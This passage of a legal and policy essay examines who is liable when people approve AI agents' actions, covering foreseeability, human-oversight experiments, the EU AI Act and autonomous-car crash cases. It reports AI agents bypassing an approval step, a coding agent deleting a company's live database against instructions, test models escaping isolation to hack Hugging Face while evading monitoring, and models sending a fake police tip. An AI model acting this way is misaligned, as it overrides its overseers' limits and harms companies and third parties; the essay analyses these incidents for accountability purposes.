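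The same choice decides IMDA's main example. A company deploys a trading agent, which steals from other users' accounts. Some members of the working group argued that the company could foresee financial loss, from bad trades if nothing else, and that the theft was only the manner in which the loss occurred. The company would then be liable even though nobody there had imagined a theft. The paper concedes that the line between type and manner can be fine. The result changes with the description:

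| How a court describes the harm | Could the company have foreseen it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | Yes | The victims can recover if the company was careless |
| Financial loss to other users of the exchange | Perhaps, depending on what the agent could access | Uncertain |
| Theft from other users' accounts | Probably not, without some earlier warning | The victims recover nothing |

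The broadest description is too generous to the victims here. Bad trades mostly lose the company's own money or its clients' money, but the agent stole from strangers. A duty of care requires a foreseeable risk to the person harmed, so it is not enough that the company knew it might lose its own money.

The American Law Institute's newer Restatement of tort law offers a way to choose the description. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Theft is within the risk if deploying the trading agent was careless because it could get into other people's accounts, but not if the only carelessness was ignoring the agent's poor trading record. Lawyers can still argue about how to describe the carelessness, but they have to discuss the decision the approver actually made.

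### Has everyone foreseen the unforeseeable?

Some members of the IMDA group argued more boldly that, since everyone knows today's AI agents behave in unexpected ways, anyone who builds, deploys or uses one might be taken to have foreseen this and accepted the risk. Those people can also choose how much autonomy to give the agent.

The paper reports a real incident in which an AI agent fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve changes to the live system, but he was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step and put the fix in. The group discussed this as an example of how hard it is to foresee everything an agent might do. But a company that requires approval for changes has already foreseen that an unapproved change could cause trouble. The company was surprised only by how the agent got around the requirement,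 and under *Hughes* that would usually not matter.

If an approver has to foresee only that "something may go wrong," the argument goes too far, because it sets no limit on the types of harm for which a careless person must pay. A clerk who carelessly approved a $60 refund could then owe damages for whatever the AI agent did next. In *The Wagon Mound*, the company knew that an oil spill might do some sort of damage, but it did not have to pay for the fire. The paper accepts that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless somebody specifies the type of harm.

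Conversely, if nobody had to pay for a failure that nobody specifically foresaw, there would be too little liability, because AI agents can fail in a new way each time. Such a rule would also reward vagueness, because a company that gave its agent broad powers and a loosely worded goal would know less about what the agent might do, and so have a better defense, than a company that had set narrow limits.

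A more workable approach is to ask what the AI agent could access. The head of operations can't list everything the refund agent might do, but she knows that it can send money, read customer records and write emails. She should therefore foresee that it may pay the wrong person or leak someone's details, whatever the cause. She also knows the agent is unpredictable, which is a reason to give it less access. The clerk did not choose this access and may not know how far it extends, so she could foresee much less.

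This approach works well as long as the AI agent has only the access somebody meant to give it. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents obtained more access than anyone had intended.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

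Nobody had approved the deletion. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But it found a digital key on the user's computer that also gave access to the live system. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that the deletion request had valid credentials, so Railway's system carried it out like any other.

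There had been some warnings. PocketOS's founder, Crane, acknowledges in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway had documented that deleting a storage volume also deletes its backups. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old. Seven weeks before the deletion, NewMaxx (2026) had shared news of a similar accident in *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but a single headline gave a small company little notice. Railway's undo period could also have misled a careful person. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested directly by software took effect at once.

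Anyone who lets a coding agent work near a database can foresee the loss of live data as a type of harm, and how the agent got the key would not matter. It is harder to say whether PocketOS was careless. It had confined the task to the staging environment and prohibited destructive commands, which might have seemed enough in April. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it".

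Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. A claimant in a US federal court could not use that change to prove that Railway had been negligent. The rules of evidence exclude later safety improvements for that purpose because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them.

Courts are supposed to judge people by what they could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), spinal anesthetics had paralyzed two men in 1947. The hospital had stored the anesthetic's glass containers in disinfectant, which seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody knew then that this could happen, so the hospital was not negligent. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident with "1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the danger became known would have no excuse.

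After the PocketOS deletion, an approver should also know that telling an AI agent to stay in a test system does not keep it there, and should check which keys the agent can find and whether a recent backup is out of its reach. IMDA's paper cited the deletion as early as May. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A head of engineering who approves a coding agent today can hardly call such a loss unforeseeable. A consumer with a general-purpose assistant has a better excuse, and the Singapore group suggested judging such a person as a "reasonable non-technical user".

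### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were behind the intrusion.

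OpenAI had authorized a test of how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It ran the test in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Nobody had authorized the models to leave that environment or attack another company, but they did both in search of the test's answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

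The warnings here were much more specific than in the PocketOS case. Around the end of May, a team inside OpenAI noticed AI agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and begun probing the site as early as May, but this does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time.

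OpenAI would find it hard to argue that this type of harm was unforeseeable. A company that isolates a hacking test has already considered that the models might attack something outside the test. The dispute would be over whether OpenAI was careless to rely on the isolation, and the answer probably changed over time. Before anyone had seen an agent reach the internet, OpenAI could say it had taken a sensible precaution, but by June 27 it had evidence that the precaution was failing.

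Looking back in its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Their meaning may well be clearer now, but the company received those signals before the July intrusion.

The on-call staff had in effect signed off on continuing the test. If nobody had told them what their colleagues saw a month earlier, they could foresee less than the company could. A court could combine what different employees knew when judging the company's precautions, but it would be unfair to treat one employee as having known all of it.

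Someone who approves a hacking test now should expect that the models may escape, and should make sure that a person on duty knows about earlier warnings and can stop the test. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws when their proper tools did not work, so developers have a specific reason to check their own training for the same problem. This evidence is much less relevant to what a retailer with an ordinary refund agent could foresee.

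### When nobody intended the crime

Foreseeing a hack may make someone negligent, but usually not a criminal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or intentionally damage one. Even its offense of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access.

In the Hugging Face incident, software carried out the intrusion, and there is no sign that the people who approved the test intended it. Software can't be convicted, and prosecutors can't combine its actions with the intentions of a person who wanted something else. This gap is the reason for Gabriel Weil's warning, in Stanciuc's report, about acts that would be crimes if a human committed them.

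According to IMDA's paper, the gap begins when an AI agent departs from its instructions, because there may then be no human intention behind the act. If the agent does what someone told it to do, a court can look to that person's intention, so someone who orders an agent to break into a rival's network is in no better position than someone who does it by hand. The agent's written reasoning would not show what the approver wanted. Even an accurate account would show only what the agent was trying to do, and the paper cautions that the reasoning may not accurately reflect how the agent reached its decision.

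Weil's point is strongest for criminal law. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, and the June alert would help its case. But the gap also affects some claims for damages. A victim can sue under the hacking statute only by showing that someone violated it, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. A stranger who loses money to an AI agent's hack could therefore have no claim under the statute or in negligence.

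The intent requirement is a valuable protection for the individual approver. An employee who misjudges an alert at night may deserve criticism or even lose her job, but she hasn't done what a hacker does. But the intent requirement also protects the company that decided how to run the test. Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill would narrow this gap in liability because it wouldn't require anyone to have intended the hack.

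### Whose state of mind counts

Courts have had to decide whose knowledge matters when software acts with no person watching. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had failed to update some security credentials, which cut it off from outside price data. As a result, a trading program belonging to another company, B2C2, sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

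Quoine relied on a rule that can undo a contract if one side made a mistake and the other knew. But software had made the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine. As IMDA's paper recounts, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the prices as a gross error.

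The case concerned a contract and a program that followed fixed rules, so it does not settle how to treat AI agents or negligence. It is still a useful comparison for standing permissions, because a manager who lets an AI agent pay refunds under $100 also decides in advance and is absent when it acts. The majority's approach made sense for B2C2's program because the programmer had chosen its rules, but an AI agent can do things that neither its programmer nor the manager considered. If only their knowledge at the outset counts, often nobody will have known what the agent would do, and the paper warns that the people who control it could then disclaim responsibility.

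The dissenting judge's question works better for obvious mistakes. If the refund agent offers a customer $90 for a $6 mug, any reasonable clerk would see that something is wrong. The paper's objection is that businesses could not be sure which deals would stand, because that would depend on what a court later found reasonable. In a negligence case, the question could also be unfair to the manager, because a mistake that is obvious to anyone looking at the refund may have been hard to predict when she set the limit.

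Negligence law can avoid this choice by considering when the manager learned something. As with negligent retention, leaving a permission in place after hearing that the agent pays out on false complaints is a new decision, and a court can judge it by what she knew at that point. The clerk who approved one refund left no permission in place that she could later withdraw, so what she learned afterwards should not count against her.

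### What would settle the question

The most useful development would be an appeal court ruling on how specifically an approver must foresee the harm. A court might have to decide, for example, whether breaking into a stranger's computer is a type of harm or just one way of causing financial loss. The first answer would give approvers without a relevant warning a strong defense, while the second could let many more victims recover from a careless approver.

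Courts will also need reliable records of what people knew and when. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS gives the date, the model and a short description. It can help show what a careful deployer could have learned after April, but not whether a particular approver had heard about the incident. A court would need internal alerts and messages from the approver's company to establish that. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in August, and other states have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios.

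Stanciuc reports that on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. To help decide who was at fault, such reports would have to record what access the AI agent had, who received each warning and what they could do about it. A report on the Hugging Face intrusion that mentioned only the decision of June 27 would make the on-call staff look responsible. Whether that would be fair depends partly on whether anyone had told them what their colleagues saw a month earlier.

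## Whether people can check what they are asked to approve

An approver may foresee that an AI agent will sometimes pay the wrong person but be unable to tell which payments are wrong. The rules on supervising paralegals, junior doctors and brokers assume that a diligent supervisor has a fair chance of catching a mistake. Recent experiments have tested this assumption on people overseeing AI. In most of these experiments, participants missed more than half of the errors.

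### Automation bias and lost attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that aviation researchers described the bias first and that others later found it among doctors who use decision-support software.

The review's clearest estimate comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, which shows that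 experience is only partial protection against wrong suggestions. These figures do not predict how often radiologists miss errors in practice, because a hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong on 12 mammograms in 40.

Attention also fades when a person passively watches a machine that nearly always works, an effect psychologists call vigilance decrement. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system that controls engine power malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. They could not recover when the autopilot disengaged.

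Lapses of attention and automation bias need different remedies. Putting more evidence on the screen will not help a person whose attention has lapsed, because they do not look at it, and a person with automation bias may look at the evidence and still defer to the machine.

### Three experiments with AI agents

In the largest of the recent tests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with its agent. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests overall. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

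Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the human testers had refused only six of those. On these numbers, having a person review the commands it let through would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm. Someone guarding her own company's database might well read more carefully. But low stakes do not easily explain why people got worse during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

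In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied subtler errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write short programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

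In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often the wrong kind. One program added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its own work. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the total was not zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but failed to see what it meant. This is awkward for a duty to supervise that requires only reasonable efforts, because many of these people had made an effort.

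Participants seemed to become more alert for a short time after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is suggestive at best. Participants also did better in the second half of the study, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. They fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%, mainly because their checks were better targeted. Some of this improvement may come from practice, but it suggests that an employer can improve checking by telling approvers what they missed.

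*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who did not work in software, which makes them closer to the retailer's clerk. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Another group, which first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, blocked about 40%.

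The standing rules failed mainly because participants approved actions they had not requested. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 that went ahead, 133 had human approval. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

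An unrequested action is also not necessarily harmful. Some participants may have noticed the lounge pass and approved it because they wanted it. The 60% catch rate is therefore hard to compare with Anthropic's 14%, which concerned commands that nobody should have approved.

### Clearer screens and more time

Showing approvers more information, or presenting it better, may not make their checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the ordinary display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

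Medical studies have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to be right, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

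The effect of time is less certain. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But someone who finds a defect then has to fix it, which may account for some of the extra time. In interviews before the experiment, users said they checked less when they were in a hurry. Dissanayake and colleagues did not impose deadlines to test this.

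### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, before the later figure of 97%, and the company attributed the 93% to "approval fatigue". Such high rates do not by themselves prove that nobody is checking.

They don't prove that, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an approver sees 200 requests a day, one request in 500 is harmful, and she catches 30% of the harmful ones. In a year of 250 working days:

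- she sees 50,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful;
- she refuses 30 of the harmful ones;
- she approves the other 70.

If she refuses nothing else, her approval rate is 99.94%, compared with 99.8% for a perfect approver and 100% for someone who approves everything without looking. The approval rate barely distinguishes the three. The measure that matters is the share of harmful requests she catches, which nobody can calculate without knowing which requests were harmful.

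How users treat different kinds of request is better evidence. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. So the same people do object when requests are larger and less frequent. Plans may also need changing more often, whether or not they are dangerous.

Approval rates also leave out anyone who has turned approval prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. The share of sessions without manual approval doubles as users gain experience. Anthropic cautions that this may partly reflect people changing a default setting they never liked, rather than growing trust alone.

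The approver in the example also has little time for each decision. Reviewing 200 requests takes an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each, and almost 17 hours at five minutes each, which might be enough time to open the underlying records. An employer who wants the longer review has to hire more people or send the approver fewer requests.

### Kolt's argument about speed and scale

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring was already an imperfect way to control human delegates. Clients often hire an expert because they lack the expert's skill, so they cannot fully judge the work. Some decisions, such as an investment adviser's choices, are impossible to judge when they are made.

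Kolt thinks AI agents make this worse. They may act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. They may also do things nobody would have predicted, and take on jobs whose quality is hard to measure, such as running an online shop. Kolt concludes that human oversight is not enough on its own, and that relying on it too heavily defeats the purpose of using an agent. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways, and people may trust the arrangement more than it deserves. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent or punish them.

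This argument is convincing for a person who watches an AI agent while it works. It is less convincing for a person whose approval the agent needs before it acts, because the agent has to wait, however fast it is. Waiting slows the work, and a company under pressure to clear the queue will be tempted to hurry the approver. There are also checks that people can do. A clerk can compare two account numbers if she has both in front of her and enough time.

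In its January 2026 governance framework for AI agents, Singapore's IMDA accepts that people cannot review everything and advises organizations to reserve human approval for significant actions, such as those that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. Routine actions can then go ahead within limits set beforehand.

In the example above, suppose software handles the routine requests and sends the approver only 10 a day. The same 100 minutes then give her 10 minutes for each. If she still sees all 100 harmful requests, about one in 25 of the requests she reviews is now harmful, so she has more reason to expect one. If she catches 70% of them, she approves 30 harmful actions a year instead of 70. Even if the software wrongly treats 20 harmful requests as routine and she misses 24 of the other 80, 44 harmful actions go through, which is still fewer than 70.

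The 70% is an assumption, though, and Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt it. A third group of participants had an AI reviewer that approved eight routine actions and left the other 10 to them, including all seven unrequested ones. They made 10 decisions instead of the 18 made by people who had to review every action, yet they blocked a slightly smaller share of the unrequested actions, 53.9%. Eighteen decisions may be too few to tire anyone out, so the experiment could have missed the main benefit of asking less often. Still, it suggests that fewer requests will not help much if the approver can't tell what is wrong with them.

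The framework also makes responsibility depend on how actions are sorted. If software misclassifies a harmful payment as routine, no approver sees it, so she cannot reasonably be blamed for it. Responsibility moves to whoever decided which actions were significant, who usually had more time to think than an approver does.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

European law is unusual in naming automation bias outright. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and credit scoring. Their providers (the Act's word for developers) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing this must be able to:

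- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, a deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. If each checker catches 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair catches 51%. Automation bias makes both checkers likely to accept the same convincing false match, so the real gain is probably smaller.

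Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement is the most relevant to the retailer's clerk. If she risks her job by refusing too many requests, she lacks real authority, even if the screen has a "no" button.

Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. The same regulation softened the duty to train staff in using AI, so companies need only take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. That duty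 already applies, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes.

The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Even where the Act applies, *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes it for giving providers the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, when the bias also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer sets a quota of 300 requests a day. According to the article, a duty to make people "aware" of something may also be hard to enforce. The experiments suggest that a person can understand automation bias and still miss the defect.

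### A proposed standard for negligence

Htin's article, in the online Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, tries to turn these concerns into a test that courts could use. It starts from a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

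B < P × L

Suppose the employer could raise the approver's catch rate from 30% to 70% by redesigning the approval step for $20,000 a year. That would stop 40 more harmful actions a year. If each costs its victim $1,000 on average, the redesign prevents $40,000 of harm, and under this formula the employer is careless not to pay for it. If the average is $300, the redesign prevents only $12,000 of harm, so the employer is not careless.

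Htin points out that the formula breaks down when the precaution is a human check that nobody can perform. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumors that doctors cannot see, asking a doctor to verify each result by eye is asking for the impossible. The burden is effectively infinite, so a doctor who fails to do it is not negligent. Htin would therefore define the precaution as a set of steps that companies can take and courts can verify:

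- **Deployers** would have to design the human's job around what people can do. They might slow the decision down, for example by making a judge write down reasons before seeing an AI risk score. They would also have to show when the system is uncertain and train staff on how it fails.
- **Developers** would have to show that their systems are robust. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognized risk-management standard.
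- **Both** would have to keep monitoring the system after its release, fix known faults and report serious failures to a central database.

Most of this would help the person who signed, because a court would examine the job she was given before judging how well she did it. A hospital whose doctors cannot see the tumors could still test the tool on scans whose outcomes it already knows, and the proposal assigns that kind of work to the organizations able to do it.

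The weak point is the reliance on recognized standards, because a company could complete all the paperwork and still run an approval step that catches 14% of dangerous actions. Htin would also consider deploying an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without aids that explain its output a breach of duty, but such explanations have a poor record of improving accuracy. Courts would do better to ask whether the company measured the effect of its safeguards.

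Learned Hand also decided *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which he held tugboat owners liable for sending out boats without working radios, even though most tugs had none. He reasoned that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Employers are likely to argue that every other company's approval screen is just as bad, and the case is a precedent against that defense.

### How to tell whether an approval step is real

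The most direct evidence is the share of fake harmful requests that an approver refuses when the deployer mixes them into the real ones, as Anthropic did. With 100 fakes, a catch rate of 30% would mean that the true rate was probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show that the approval step is weak. At two fakes a day, the test would take 50 working days. The fakes should include errors that are hard to spot, and the deployer should compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift.

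The test result matters legally even if the deployer does not act on it. A company that knows its approvers catch 30% of harmful requests cannot credibly describe their approval as the main safeguard. An approver who did as well as other careful people in the same test has good evidence that she was not negligent, unless the request she approved was much easier to catch than the fake ones in the test. A company that has never tested its approval step can offer only its own assurance that it works.

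The time a reviewer spends on each decision can show that she could not have checked it properly. If a proper check means opening two records and the log shows approvals four seconds apart, she was not doing it. Longer times are much weaker evidence that she checked, because she may have stared at the screen or run the wrong test. An investigator should also ask how many requests her employer expected her to clear, since the workload may have allowed only four seconds for each.

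Finally, there should be a record of refusals and what followed them. Approvers evidently had some authority if their managers upheld their refusals, but little if managers routinely reversed them or marked down the people who refused most. An empty record is ambiguous, because the AI agent may have done only harmless things that nobody had reason to refuse. Fake requests that should be refused can resolve the ambiguity, since approvers who were really checking would have stopped at least some of them.

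An approver's own account is poor evidence of whether she checked properly. People who had missed a defect were usually confident that they had not, so a clerk may sincerely testify that she checked every refund carefully. The deployer's computer records are better evidence, and a court should expect the deployer to produce them before it accepts that the clerk had a real chance to say no.

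## Whom prosecutors, juries and the public blame when automation fails

Elish predicts that when an automated system fails, people will blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Two fatal car crashes partly test this prediction. In Arizona, prosecutors won a conviction against the person in the driver's seat and charged nobody at the company that built the system. In Florida, jurors put most of the fault on the driver but ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million.

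### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each new classification erased the record of her earlier movements, so the software could not predict her path. Uber also had not designed it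 to expect people to cross outside crosswalks.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could only make the crash less severe. Uber relied on Vasquez to deal with the emergency.

According to the NTSB, Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the trip looking toward it. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

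Uber had removed several other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency and left the Volvo's system on. Five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras recorded its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

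The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

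Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking inexplicable. The NTSB had recognized that a person who has ridden the same route dozens of times without incident will stop paying attention, yet it still put Vasquez first and Uber second. The ranking is hard to defend on causal grounds, since the crash might not have happened if either had acted differently. The board says it does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. But news reports don't always distinguish its findings of cause from findings of blame. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* says the board found Vasquez's inattention to be the "main cause".

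### Why only the driver faced charges

The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to a neighboring county. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the criminal law did not cover Uber's conduct. She also recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

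In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist, the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, and that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury chose between these accounts. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

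The outcome is close to what Elish would predict. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) noted that headlines first blamed Uber, then within days focused on the driver's distraction. The driver, who had the least say over how Uber ran its tests, later received the criminal penalty.

But Vasquez had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. She could have kept her eyes on the road, and Uber prohibited using a phone while driving. Nobody can stay fully alert for hours just by trying, but according to the NTSB she was also choosing to watch something else. A fairer test of Elish's prediction would be a case in which the safety driver was watching the road and still reacted too late. The Tempe case doesn't show whether prosecutors would have charged that driver.

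The Tempe crash shows that a company can make a lapse much more likely without facing charges when it happens. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and pointed out that Vasquez had completed the same trip 73 times. A retailer that has a clerk approve 300 refunds a day also creates conditions in which somebody will eventually miss an error. The clerk is better off than Vasquez in one respect, because a wrong refund is much less likely than a death to interest a prosecutor.

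In a second case, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. LAist reports that this was believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated driving system.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

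The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes facts that count against both the driver, McGee, and Tesla. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, and that it was his job to stop at signs. But he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, a parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither warned him about them nor braked.

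Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let McGee activate it on this two-lane country road. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla had a record of this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

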